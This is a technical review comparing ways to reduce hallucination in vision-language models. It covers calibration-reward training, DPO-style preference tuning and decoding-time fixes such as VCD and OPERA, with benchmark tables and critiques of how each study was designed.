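Large gains are possible without confidence training. In *DreamRealm*, Cui, Chai and colleagues (2026) start from false answers to which a model assigns high probability and edit the image to make each one true. If a model tends to call a blue umbrella red, they make an edited copy of the photograph in which the umbrella is red. They then train the model to match each answer to the image that supports it. This raised the HallusionBench accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B by 7.26 points. In the SAVOR experiment, accuracy-only GRPO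 raised HallusionBench accuracy by 8 to 9 points, but from a lower starting point.

### When reinforcement learning adds hallucinations

Accuracy-only training can also make hallucination worse. Pan, Gan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B in several ways in *Ground What You See*, an AAAI paper. In the table, VideoHallucer measures resistance to hallucination about videos, MathVista tests visual mathematics, and MMVU tests expert knowledge applied to videos. Higher scores are better on all three.

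| Training | VideoHallucer | POPE | MathVista | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5 | 84.4 | 63.7 | 57.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43.5 | 82.2 | 54.7 | 62.7 |
| Standard GRPO | 42.3 | 83.6 | 69.3 | 62.1 |
| Their method | 50.8 | 88.7 | 69.4 | 65.6 |

Standard GRPO improved reasoning but lowered both hallucination scores. The 4.2-point drop on VideoHallucer is more convincing than the 0.8-point drop on POPE, where label errors make small differences unreliable. But if the GRPO model started from the fine-tuned one, fine-tuning caused most of the drop, and GRPO recovered some of the loss on POPE.

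The SAVOR experiment appears to contradict this, but its result depends on the baseline. Accuracy-only GRPO raised InternVL3-8B's F1 on POPE by 5.7 points in that experiment, yet the trained model scored 0.2 points below the 91.1 that its developers reported for the untrained model. The training data may matter too, since SAVOR's prompts were mostly simple questions about photographs, with some aimed at hallucination.

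Pan and colleagues give three reasons why reinforcement learning might add hallucinations, and test a remedy for each. The first is that a model reasons from its own early description of the image. If it writes "three dogs" when the picture shows two, later steps may repeat the error. Their method has the model plan where to look and write a caption before it reasons. A separate language model then receives only the caption and the question, and the first model earns a reward if the second answers correctly.

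The researchers' second reason is that repeatedly rewarding answers to questions the model already gets right makes its outputs less varied and more confident. They therefore sampled 64 responses to each training question and kept the half of the questions with the most variable rewards. A model trained only on easy questions had low entropy on a sample of chart questions, meaning it strongly favoured particular words.

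The third reason is interference between examples. An update on one question can change the model's answers to unrelated ones, such as by making the model more likely to report a surfboard in any outdoor scene. The researchers estimate this influence from the similarity between two examples' gradients, and add a loss that keeps that similarity within a moderate range.

| Version | VideoHallucer | POPE |
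|---|---|---|
| Full method | 50.8 | 88.7 |
| No captions | 47.6 | 85.2 |
| Captions without the caption reward | 48.6 | 86.6 |
| All training questions | 49.4 | 87.5 |
| Easy questions only | 47.7 | 86.6 |
| No control of interference | 48.3 | 86.8 |

Removing the captions had the largest effect on both tests, which best supports the first explanation. The evidence for the second is less direct. Easy questions gave worse results than varied ones, as it predicts, but the researchers did not measure calibration, so they did not test whether overconfidence caused the extra errors.

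## How does calibration training compare with preference tuning such as DPO?

Earlier training to reduce visual hallucination often used preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. The answers in an ordinary pair don't state a confidence level, so preference tuning on them can change the model's confidence only as a side effect.

### The DPO loss

The main method is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Earlier methods trained a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then used reinforcement learning to raise its scores. DPO pursues the same goal with one loss per pair and doesn't need to sample outputs during training:

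loss = −log σ(β × gap), where gap = log(π(A) / π₀(A)) − log(π(B) / π₀(B))

A is the preferred answer and B is the rejected answer for the same image and prompt. π(A) is the probability that the model being trained gives to the whole answer A, and π₀(A) is the probability from the reference model, usually a frozen copy from before training. The ratio π(A) / π₀(A) is how many times more likely A has become. The gap compares this ratio with the same ratio for B.

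The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns the scaled gap into the predicted probability that a judge prefers A to B. The constant β, often 0.1, controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference. With a smaller β, the model must change its probabilities more to reach the same loss.

For the photograph of two dogs under a blue umbrella, caption A is "Two dogs are asleep under an umbrella" and caption B replaces "Two dogs" with "Three dogs". The table shows our calculation of the loss at β = 0.1 as A becomes more likely relative to B.

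| Odds of A against B, compared with the start | Predicted chance that A is preferred | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 4 times higher | 0.53 | 0.626 |
| 100 times higher | 0.61 | 0.489 |
| 10,000 times higher | 0.72 | 0.335 |
| 10 billion times higher | 0.91 | 0.095 |

The DPO loss keeps falling as the gap widens and never reaches zero. The pair's weight in the update drops from 0.5 in the first row to 0.09 in the last, so the push to widen the gap weakens but never reverses. By contrast, the squared penalty in RLCR and SAVOR rises again once stated confidence exceeds the chance of being right.

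DPO has a stopping point when judges disagree. If 70% of them prefer caption A to caption B, the loss is lowest when the predicted chance of that preference is 0.7. At β = 0.1, the model's odds of producing A rather than B are then about 4,800 times what they were at the start of training (our derivation). DPO can therefore learn a calibrated estimate of how often people prefer a caption, but not of how likely the caption is to be true. *Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) draws a similar distinction between the probability of a preference and the probability of an output. It argues that DPO makes models overconfident because it rewards a wider gap between the preferred and rejected outputs, whatever their absolute probabilities.

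The loss also doesn't require A, the true caption, to become more likely. Doubling the probability of A and halving that of B makes the odds of A over B four times higher, but so does halving the probability of A and cutting that of B to an eighth. In the second case, the model writes the true caption less often than before.

### How the main methods build their pairs

To build training data for HA-DPO, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Hallucinations*, had the model being trained describe images, then gave GPT-4 the descriptions and detailed human annotations of the images. GPT-4 corrected the false claims, then rewrote the original and corrected descriptions in the same style. Without this rewriting, the model could learn to favor GPT-4's style instead of its factual corrections, and after training it eventually repeated the same word or sentence.

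In *RLHF-V*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked people to correct the false segments of 1,400 responses, which averaged 64 words and 2.65 corrections each. Objects accounted for 41% of the corrections, positions for 20%, numbers for 17% and attributes for 10%. The loss gives corrected words more weight than unchanged ones. In a human evaluation, the share of responses with any hallucination fell from 74.7% to 55.5%, although part of the gain came from further training on ordinary visual questions.

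Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that a small model did about as well on MMHal-Bench after DPO training without images as it did after training with them. The model could apparently learn which answers sound better without learning to check them against a picture. Their method, mDPO, adds pairs that match the same answer with the original image and with a small random crop of it. It also adds a term that discourages the preferred answer from becoming less likely. On the same data, standard DPO lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's hallucination rate on MMHal-Bench from 58% to 56%, and mDPO lowered it to 42%. The share of objects that the model's AMBER descriptions covered also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%.

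In *Mitigating Object Hallucination in MLLMs via Data-augmented Phrase-level Alignment*, Sarkar, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2024) trained HALVA by replacing true phrases in correct responses with plausible false ones, for example changing "white shirt" to "black dress". Their loss compares only the altered phrases, and a separate term keeps the model's other word probabilities close to the original. They argue that a loss on the whole response gives a noisy signal, because most words in a hallucinated response may be correct.

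### Training on the model's own outputs

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) attributes much of the difference in performance between earlier methods to whether their preference pairs resemble the model's own output. If the model would almost never write a GPT-4 caption, even a ten-billion-fold increase in that caption's probability may have little effect on what it writes. The paper's method therefore has an expert model correct the model's own responses, then trains the model to produce both the original and corrected versions before preference tuning. With 4,800 samples, it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's hallucination rate on AMBER by 13.26% compared with the best earlier method, which used 16,000.

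*Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) reports better results when the rejected answers contain hallucinations that the model itself tends to produce than when they contain ones written by GPT-4o.

Other successors to DPO changed the loss. *Context Blindness in DPO* (2026) applies the loss to two versions of each input and adds a term that compares them. On Qwen2-VL-2B, this gave an AMBER hallucination score of 16.1, compared with 39.9 for standard DPO, although an earlier variant had already reached 17.5. *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) includes a "calibration loss" that rewards the model when a clear image makes the preferred answer more likely than a degraded one does. This loss also keeps falling as the difference in likelihood grows (our derivation), so it encourages the model to use the image but does not specify how confident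 the model should be.

A model that makes fewer false claims can also give less complete descriptions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) found that coverage fell along with hallucination in every model it considered.

### Does a stronger teacher train a student to guess?

*Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) argues that learning from a stronger model can itself cause hallucination. Suppose the stronger model mentions a small computer mouse beside a laptop, but the student model can't make out the mouse. Because the student can't learn to see the mouse from this example, it can instead learn to mention small objects that often appear near laptops, whether or not it sees them.

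To test this, they fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on descriptions written by Qwen3-VL-8B, a much stronger model. LLaVA's F1 on POPE fell below its original 85.9%, and fell further as they added more data. With 10,000 descriptions, CHAIR on AMBER rose from 7.6% to 9.2%, and the share of descriptions with a hallucination rose from 31.2% to 62.7%. When they trained LLaVA on its own descriptions instead, these scores hardly changed.

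The doubling probably overstates the effect. If every object mentioned had an equal and independent chance of being invented, the rise in CHAIR would raise the share of descriptions with a hallucination to only about 37% (our calculation). The rest of the increase could come from the student copying its teacher's habit of mentioning more objects. The experiment also used supervised fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that DPO on a teacher's pairs has the same effect. The drop on POPE is better evidence for the claim, since caption length can't directly affect yes/no answers.

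Chen and colleagues propose that the student model supervise itself, because it is more accurate at judging claims than at generating them. LLaVA might describe a clock that isn't in the image, yet answer "No" when asked whether the image contains a clock. The researchers collected the invented objects in LLaVA's captions of 500 images, asked LLaVA whether each one was present, and deleted those for which it answered "No". The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49% to 36%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

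By our calculation, the model said that only about 39% of the objects it had hallucinated were absent, and confirmed the rest. The researchers asked only about objects they knew were hallucinated, so the test doesn't show how many real objects the model would have denied.

Their method, OSCAR, builds pairs by searching through possible captions:

1. The model proposes several versions of the next sentence.
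2. It judges whether each sentence mentions an object that isn't in the image. The probability it gives to "No" is the sentence's score.
3. The system completes the caption and compares its objects with COCO's annotations. A caption with an unlisted object earns nothing more. Otherwise the model rates the caption's consistency, fluency and redundancy, which adds up to one point.
4. The system passes these scores back to earlier sentences, so a sentence that tends to lead to later errors loses value.

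Chen and colleagues paired the best complete caption with the worst one, and at each step they paired the chosen sentence with its worst alternative. They trained the model with DPO on 120,000 such pairs, then used the updated model to produce new ones, for three rounds in all.

| Measure | LLaVA-1.5-7B before | After | LLaVA-1.5-13B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions with an invented object | 49.0% | 27.6% | 44.8% | 5.4% |
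| AMBER descriptions with a hallucination | 31.2% | 17.2% | 30.3% | 8.0% |
| Objects covered on AMBER | 49.6% | 45.7% | 50.9% | 47.6% |
| POPE F1 | 85.9% | 86.2% | 86.7% | 87.3% |

Captions improved greatly, especially for the larger model, but coverage fell by three to four points. POPE scores hardly changed. The training may therefore have taught the models to leave out objects they were unsure about more than it taught them to recognise objects.

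OSCAR relies on human annotations, which it uses for the check in step 3, as well as the model's own judgment. After one round on the 7B model, searching with the model's own sentence scores lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 49.0% to 45.6%. Searching with the annotation check and quality rating instead lowered it to 44.0%, and combining both kinds of score lowered it to 32.0%.

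DPO's contribution is also unclear. Supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 of OSCAR's preferred captions reduced the share of AMBER descriptions with hallucinations to 15.4%, compared with 17.2% after three rounds of DPO. Choosing good captions that the model could have written itself may matter more than comparing them with bad ones. Despite its name, OSCAR doesn't train the model to state its confidence, and the evaluation doesn't measure calibration.

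### Preference tuning in the SAVOR experiment

Ding and colleagues compared SAVOR with the four older methods and with POVID. According to *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs* (2026), POVID keeps an accurate answer as the preferred one and creates the rejected one by inserting plausible errors or distorting the image. The table gives the results for InternVL3-8B.

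| Training | POPE F1 | HallusionBench | AMBER CHAIR | MMHal-Bench | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 56.4 | 18.2 | 3.65 | 0.175 |
| POVID | 88.9 | 62.0 | 11.6 | 4.21 | 0.216 |
| HALVA | 89.7 | 62.5 | 10.9 | 4.34 | 0.221 |
| mDPO | 89.3 | 63.4 | 10.6 | 4.27 | 0.236 |
| HA-DPO | 90.4 | 63.1 | 9.1 | 4.48 | 0.242 |
| RLHF-V | 90.5 | 64.6 | 8.8 | 4.52 | 0.258 |
| Accuracy-only GRPO | 90.9 | 65.3 | 8.3 | 4.59 | 0.272 |
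| SAVOR | 92.4 | 68.7 | 6.2 | 4.85 | 0.085 |

By our calculation, RLHF-V achieved 67% to 78% of SAVOR's improvement on each of the four hallucination tests. Without its second look, SAVOR's F1 on POPE was 90.5%, the same as RLHF-V's. On Qwen3-VL-8B, RLHF-V had an F1 of 91.6% and a CHAIR of 7.9%, compared with 93.6% and 5.1% for SAVOR.

The differences in confidence are much larger. On Qwen3-VL-8B, ECE was 0.238 after HA-DPO, 0.251 after RLHF-V and 0.078 after SAVOR. Overconfidence alone cannot explain such high ECEs after preference tuning, but AUROC on adversarial POPE also favours SAVOR. For InternVL3-8B, AUROC fell from 0.645 to 0.618 with HA-DPO and to 0.605 with RLHF-V, while it was 0.864 with SAVOR.

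Ding and colleagues argue that preference tuning leaves models poorly calibrated because it relies on comparisons. However, accuracy-only GRPO, which scores answers as right or wrong, had an even higher ECE. A simpler explanation is that neither kind of training rewarded accurate confidence.

### Was the comparison fair?

Retraining every method on SAVOR's prompts controls for differences in the data. But most of those prompts come from question-answering datasets, which supply a correct answer and no rejected one. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers turned them into the preference pairs that DPO needs.

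Short answers also remove what made some of these methods distinctive. RLHF-V gives corrected words extra weight, then divides by the total weight. If the whole answer is "red" and the correction is "blue", the extra weight cancels out (our derivation). HA-DPO matches the styles of responses, but a one-word answer has little style to match. The researchers used each method's official settings, which its developers had chosen for other models and longer responses.

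The confidence comparison is less even because the preference methods as published don't teach a model to state its confidence, and Ding and colleagues don't describe giving them SAVOR's supervised first stage. Some of the preference-tuned models' outputs may therefore have received the default confidence of 1.0. As expected, the results show that preference tuning alone doesn't produce useful stated confidence, but they don't show whether the tuned models had useful confidence that another method could have read.

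Xie and colleagues used such a method on text. They asked the model "Is this answer correct?" and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" or, for questions with a fixed set of answers, used the probabilities of those answers. They then trained Qwen3-4B on the same data from seven tasks with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning lowered average ECE from 0.163 to 0.034 and raised AUROC from 0.806 to 0.879, while GRPO and DPO both made the model's confidence less reliable. This supports the claim that DPO harms confidence estimates, but suggests that ordinary reinforcement learning does too.

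*Forward versus Backward* (2026) found a similar effect when a language model checked its own reasoning. The model flagged 67.8% of its errors before DPO, 44.7% after one version of DPO training, and 46.3% after the other.

### Where preference tuning has the advantage

A calibration reward depends on whether an answer is right. That is easy to check for "How many dogs are there?" but not for a 200-word description with nine true claims and one false one. With preference tuning, an annotator only has to correct the false claim or choose the better description. RLHF-V's human corrections covered positions, numbers and actions, which can't be checked against a list of objects.

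A reward for the final answer can also reinforce a lucky guess. *Staying VIGILant* (2026) uses this argument to support preference tuning and compares its own method, VIGIL, with GRPO on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. GRPO did well on visual mathematics but did worse than VIGIL on hallucination. GRPO's reward was accuracy on POPE questions, so the result doesn't apply directly to training with a calibration reward.

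Preference tuning can also teach confidence if the preference pairs are designed for it. *LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) did this for text-only language models. It sampled ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions and removed the answer from each response. A second model, the listener, then accepted or rejected each response based on how confident it sounded. The best outcomes were accepting a right answer and rejecting a wrong one. Rejecting a right answer ranked lower, and accepting a wrong one ranked lowest. These rankings produced about 14,000 pairs for DPO.

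The next table shows how well the listener's probability of accepting a response matched whether the answer was right. "Correctness only" means DPO on pairs where the right answer is preferred to the wrong one, regardless of how the answers sound.

| Speaker model and training | AUROC | ECE | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.8% |
| Correctness only | 0.58 | 0.16 | 8.9% |
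| LACIE | 0.74 | 0.12 | 25.3% |
| Llama3-70B, none | 0.53 | 0.27 | 12.9% |
| Correctness only | 0.65 | 0.21 | 12.2% |
| LACIE | 0.80 | 0.14 | 32.8% |

The loss was the same in both kinds of training, so the difference came from the preference pairs. LACIE also reduced how often people accepted wrong answers. Five annotators judged responses to questions they didn't know the answers to, and accepted 17 of 41 wrong answers from the trained Mistral model, compared with 32 of 42 from the original (our calculation from the published counts). They accepted nearly as many right answers as before, 30 instead of 31. Some of the extra rejections were probably of replies such as "I don't know", which the trained model gave much more often.

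Calibration training can itself use preference tuning. *Object-Level Verbalized Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language Models via Semantic Perturbation* (2025) does this for the confidence that vision-language models state about objects in images. The method alters part of an image to make an object harder or easier to identify. It then uses supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning to teach the model to state lower confidence in hallucinated objects and higher confidence in real ones.

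### Can a pair teach a probability?

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) argues that DPO is better than GRPO at calibrating the separate claims in a long text. Rollouts in a GRPO group make different claims, so differences in their rewards mostly reflect the claims themselves rather than how well calibrated the confidence in them is. The paper instead pairs two versions of the same text that differ only in their confidence numbers. The preferred version has lower confidence in the wrong claims and higher confidence in the right ones. This isolates the confidence numbers, which SAVOR can't do because it uses a single advantage for each rollout.

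But preference pairs that compare stated confidences can teach a model to overstate its confidence, as an unsquared penalty would. Suppose a model calls many similar-looking umbrellas blue and is right 70% of the time. For each umbrella, a trainer compares confidences of 0.7 and 0.9 and prefers the one closer to the outcome, which counts as 1 if the model is right and 0 if it is wrong. The trainer therefore prefers 0.9 in 70% of the pairs, and DPO with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds of stating 0.9 rather than 0.7 by about 4,800 (our derivation).

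The trainer can avoid this by estimating the success rate from many samples and always preferring the stated confidence closest to it. The estimate then determines the right level of confidence, and DPO only teaches the model to state it. *TUR-DPO* (2026) instead uses uncertainty to give less weight to unreliable preference pairs. It reports lower ECE and Brier scores than standard DPO, but calculates them from the confidence of verifiers and judges, not from the confidence that the trained model states.

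No study seems to have compared DPO with a calibration reward for vision-language models using equal data and compute. SAVOR used the same prompts for both methods, but its reinforcement learning generated about 1.6 million rollouts (eight per prompt, over two passes), while DPO on a fixed set of pairs generates none during training. In a fairer test, every model would learn the same confidence format, and the DPO pairs would be built from the rollouts that GRPO scores. Some pairs would differ only in confidence, and each model would be allowed a second look equally often.

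## How does calibration training compare with fixes applied during decoding?

A decoding fix changes how a trained model produces or checks its output without changing its weights. It needs no training run, but it adds computation to every answer. The best-known fixes aim to reduce false claims but don't give the user a confidence estimate.

### How four of the fixes work

Leng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding*, run the model twice for each word, once with the image and once with a copy obscured by random noise. With the noisy copy, the model leans more on its language prior. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD) therefore subtracts the noisy prediction from the clear one:

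score = (1 + α) × (logit with the image) − α × (logit with the noisy image)

A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next word before it converts the scores into probabilities, and α is usually 1. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs under an umbrella, and the caption so far reads "On the beach there is a". With made-up logits for three words, the calculation goes like this:

| Next word | Logit, clear image | Logit, noisy image | VCD score | Probability before | Probability after |
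|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "umbrella" | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 41% | 72% |
| "surfboard" | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 50% | 24% |
| "towel" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 9% | 4% |

The noise removes most of the evidence for the umbrella but hardly changes the score of "surfboard", so subtraction puts "umbrella" ahead. If the noise had lowered the score of "surfboard" more than that of "umbrella", VCD would have made the hallucination more likely. Subtraction can also promote words that make no sense, so VCD applies a plausibility constraint, which discards any word whose probability with the clear image is less than a tenth of the top word's.

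Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *OPERA*, noticed that invented content often begins soon after a token, such as a full stop, that draws strong attention from all later tokens. They suggest that such tokens summarize the earlier text and draw attention away from the image. For each recent token, OPERA multiplies the scaled attention weights that later tokens place on it, then subtracts the largest product from the scores of the candidate next tokens. If three later tokens give a full stop scaled weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2, the product is 0.96, but three weights of 0.4 give only 0.064 (our calculation). The penalty is therefore large only when the attention is sustained.

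OPERA does this during beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and returns the one with the best total score. If the same token keeps producing the largest product, OPERA goes back to that token and picks a different next word. Huang and colleagues support their explanation by showing that the share of invented objects rises with the number of summary tokens already in the text. But captions tend to contain more invented objects toward the end anyway, so this doesn't show that the summary tokens cause them.

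*HALC* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) combines contrast with cropping. When the model writes a word that could be a visual claim, such as a noun, number or preposition, a separate object detector finds the matching part of the image. HALC then gives the model views of increasing size around that part and picks the pairs of views whose predictions differ most. It contrasts each pair in both directions, because the better view isn't known in advance. In a preliminary test, views found by exhaustive search removed over 84.5% of a model's hallucinations on average. That figure shows what perfect cropping could achieve and is weak evidence of how well HALC itself works.

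Woodpecker edits finished responses. It uses other models to pick out the objects in a response, check them against the image, and rewrite the response to match the results of that check, so the rewritten version is only as reliable as those models.

### What raised VCD's scores on POPE?

Leng and colleagues reported that visual contrastive decoding (VCD) raised F1 on POPE by up to 7.4 points, on models that are now long out of date. Even in those results, a higher F1 did not always mean fewer hallucinated objects. On adversarial questions about COCO images, VCD raised LLaVA-1.5's F1 from 77.6% to 81.3%. From the published precision and recall, we calculate that the false-positive rate (the share of absent objects reported as present) also rose, from 15% to 22%. F1 improved because the model answered "yes" for many more of the objects that were present. With InstructBLIP, the false-positive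 rate fell from 27% to 20%.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *The Mirage of Performance Gains*, trace VCD's gains to two side effects, one of which is a shift toward answering "yes". A noisy image makes LLaVA-1.5-7B answer "no" more often, so subtracting the noisy prediction pushes the final answer toward "yes". This helps when the model answers "yes" too rarely. On random COCO questions, VCD raised the share of "yes" answers from 39.2% to 46.4%, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.6%. On adversarial questions about images from GQA, the model already answered "yes" 54.0% of the time. VCD raised that to 63.3%, and accuracy fell from 80.9% to 78.0%.

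As controls, Yin and colleagues tested two changes unrelated to hallucination. They either added "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt or changed "no" to "yes" whenever the two answers had similar probabilities. The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO questions.

| Method | Random | Popular | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 87.1% | 85.8% | 83.6% |
| VCD | 88.6% | 86.2% | 81.9% |
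| Prompt asking for "yes" | 87.6% | 86.2% | 83.7% |
| Close calls changed to "yes" | 89.6% | 87.3% | 83.6% |

Changing the close calls beat VCD on all three variants.

The other side effect comes from the plausibility constraint. The baseline in the original VCD experiments used sampling, which picks each word at random according to its probability. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely word, suits yes/no questions better. In one example from Yin and colleagues, the model gives the correct answer, "no", a probability of 91.2% and "yes" 8.8%, so sampling produces the wrong answer 8.8% of the time. The constraint removes "yes" because its probability is just below a tenth of that of "no", so the model always answers correctly.

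To isolate this effect, Yin and colleagues added the constraint to ordinary sampling, without any contrast. Accuracy on GQA questions rose by an average of 1.4 points across three models, compared with 2.0 points for full VCD (our averages). Two related methods gained less than the constraint alone. SID, which contrasts the full image with its least important parts, gained 1.2 points, and ICD, which contrasts the normal prompt with a misleading one, gained 0.9. They attribute nearly all of the gains to the constraint. That is true of SID and ICD, but it leaves about 30% of VCD's gain unexplained, some of which may come from the shift toward "yes".

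For captions, VCD did harm. With greedy decoding, it raised the share of captions with an invented object from 21.6% to 25.4%.

### Does contrast ever favour the true object?

Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extended the criticism in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* by examining LLaVA-1.5-7B's internal states on 9,000 POPE questions. For the questions the model answered "yes", they tested whether VCD pushed wrong answers toward "no" more than right ones. It barely did, with an AUROC of 0.523, and it pushed 96.5% of the wrong answers further toward "yes". The model's internal states contained information about whether the object was present, but they also contained it when the image was noisy, so much of it cancelled in VCD's subtraction.

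Shifting every question's score by the same amount gave 86.9% accuracy, more than greedy decoding (85.5%) or any of the three contrastive methods. The researchers chose the amount that worked best on the test questions, but tuning a single number on 9,000 questions can't have inflated the accuracy much.

They also tested captions by InternVL3-8B, one of the models in the SAVOR experiment. With sampling, 33.5% of its captions contained an invented object, and VCD left that figure unchanged. Sampling with only the constraint lowered it to 29.7%, and greedy decoding lowered it to 29.4%.

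The most favourable evidence for contrastive decoding comes from a benchmark in *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), but it is mixed. The benchmark uses 2,000 COCO images, each with five candidate objects, and measures how often contrast widens the score gap between true and false objects. On LLaVA-1.5-7B with one true object per question, VCD widened the gap only 41.6% of the time, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. AvisC, which alters the model's internal image features, widened it 98.3% of the time and raised accuracy to 83.1%. It also improved accuracy on the other three models and on questions with several right answers. ICD helped LLaVA-1.5-7B but lowered the largest InstructBLIP model's accuracy from 21.8% to 12.8%.

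However, these accuracies come from sampling. A method that only exaggerated the model's existing preferences would widen the gap on every question where the model already favoured the true object, which would raise accuracy with sampling but not with greedy decoding (our derivation). Until someone tests AvisC with greedy decoding, it is unclear how many errors it corrects. The case against VCD is much stronger. None of the three studies tested OPERA, HALC or Woodpecker.

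### Flattening a prediction that doesn't depend on the object

A more recent method tries to reduce unjustified certainty directly. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Introspection*, proceed in four steps:

1. They compare the model's predictions for the next word with and without the image, and intervene only if the two differ enough.
2. They use the model's attention to find the region behind the suspicious word. An image-editing model then makes one picture with only that region and another with only the background.
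3. At every layer, they add the difference between the model's internal states for these two pictures to its states for the original, which strengthens the region's influence.
4. They divide the logits by a temperature T, which flattens the probabilities when T is above 1.

The temperature is

T = 1 + tanh(max(0, D_image / D_region − λ)),

where D_image measures how much removing the image changes the prediction, D_region measures how much the predictions for the two edited pictures differ, and λ is a tolerance. T is high when the image matters but the region hardly does. Liu and colleagues interpret this as the language prior dominating the visual evidence. T never exceeds 2, so in a choice between two words it can reduce a probability of 90% to 75% at the lowest (our calculation).

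The table compares the method with two older fixes. The hallucination rates are from MMHal-Bench, and the accuracies are from POPE's COCO questions.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5, hallucination | LLaVA-1.5, accuracy | Qwen3-VL, hallucination | Qwen3-VL, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 83.8% | 40.6% | 91.1% |
| VCD | 63.5% | 84.7% | 37.5% | 91.9% |
| OPERA | 58.3% | 88.3% | 39.1% | 90.9% |
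| Vision-Language Introspection | 45.6% | 89.6% | 34.4% | 92.6% |

The gains are smaller on the newer model. Very little of the improvement seems to come from the flattening, since without it LLaVA's hallucination rate rose only from 45.6% to 47.1%, or one or two questions out of 96. Without the picture of the region, the rate rose to 53.4%. Liu and colleagues use greedy decoding by default, which always picks the word with the highest score. Flattening divides every logit by the same number, so it doesn't change which word that is and shouldn't have changed the text (our derivation).

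The method can also miss the most obvious effect of a language prior. If the word "beach" makes "surfboard" likely and the image doesn't change that probability, the predictions with and without the image agree, so the method doesn't intervene (our derivation). Liu and colleagues don't report ECE, Brier score or AUROC, so we don't know whether the flattened probabilities are better calibrated.

### Decoding fixes in the SAVOR experiment

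Ding and colleagues applied the four older fixes to the untrained InternVL3-8B. They report latency for only two of them.

| Method | POPE F1 | HallusionBench | AMBER CHAIR | MMHal-Bench | MME | ECE | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.2 | 56.4 | 18.2 | 3.65 | 1,554.2 | 0.175 | 1× |
| VCD | 87.6 | 58.8 | 14.8 | 3.82 | 1,554.2 | 0.175 | about 2× |
| OPERA | 87.1 | 60.2 | 13.7 | 3.96 | 1,554.2 | 0.175 | about 1.7× |
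| HALC | 88.4 | 61.4 | 12.4 | 4.15 | 1,554.2 | 0.175 | – |
| Woodpecker | 88.1 | 60.9 | 12.9 | 4.08 | 1,554.2 | 0.175 | – |
| SAVOR | 92.4 | 68.7 | 6.2 | 4.85 | 1,552.8 | 0.085 | 1.17× |

By our calculation, the fixes achieved between 14% and 48% of SAVOR's improvement on these hallucination tests, while training for accuracy alone achieved at least 70%. With any of the four fixes, the model also scored lower on POPE than its developers reported for it without one. The paper doesn't state whether the untrained model used sampling or greedy decoding, so part of VCD's gain may again come from the plausibility constraint.

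The MME and ECE columns are a bigger problem because all four fixes have exactly the same values as the untrained model. When Yin and colleagues measured MME under greedy decoding, VCD lowered the perception score from 1,475 to 1,390. In the SAVOR experiment, the fixes changed enough answers to raise F1 on adversarial POPE by 2.6 to 4.2 points. If the model was overconfident throughout and its stated confidences stayed the same, each extra percentage point of accuracy would have lowered ECE by 0.01 (our derivation). Ding and colleagues probably copied the untrained model's values instead of measuring each fix, so the table can't show whether SAVOR is better calibrated than a model with a decoding fix.

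VCD could well make calibration worse. If the model assigns equal probability to "yes" and "no" when given the noisy image, VCD with α = 1 doubles the log-odds of the answer, which turns a probability of 90% into 98.8% (our calculation). If the model writes its confidence as text, VCD would also distort the choice of digits.

The latencies are uncertain too. Liu and colleagues measured 1.7 times the ordinary latency for VCD, close to the SAVOR paper's figure, but 9.1 times for OPERA, over five times as much. Their own method took 2.1 times the ordinary latency with about three times the memory, or 4.8 times without the extra memory. They seem to have timed a single response, since their totals are 70 to 82 tokens per method.

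### Temperature scaling

If the only goal is more accurate confidence, temperature scaling is an alternative to calibration training that takes much less compute. It uses a set of questions with known answers to find the single temperature T that makes a frozen model's confidence best fit its results. To adjust a stated confidence c, the method converts it to log-odds, log(c / (1 − c)), divides by T, and converts back. With T = 3.3, a confidence of 0.99 becomes 0.80 and 0.90 becomes 0.66.

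Temperature scaling can reduce ECE by correcting the overall level of confidence, without changing any answers. It applies the same temperature to every answer, so it preserves their ranking by confidence and leaves AUROC unchanged. No shared temperature applied to the untrained model's stated confidences could therefore have matched SAVOR's large gain in AUROC on adversarial POPE. The drop in ECE is less impressive, because temperature scaling might have achieved much of it. Ding and colleagues didn't include temperature scaling as a baseline.

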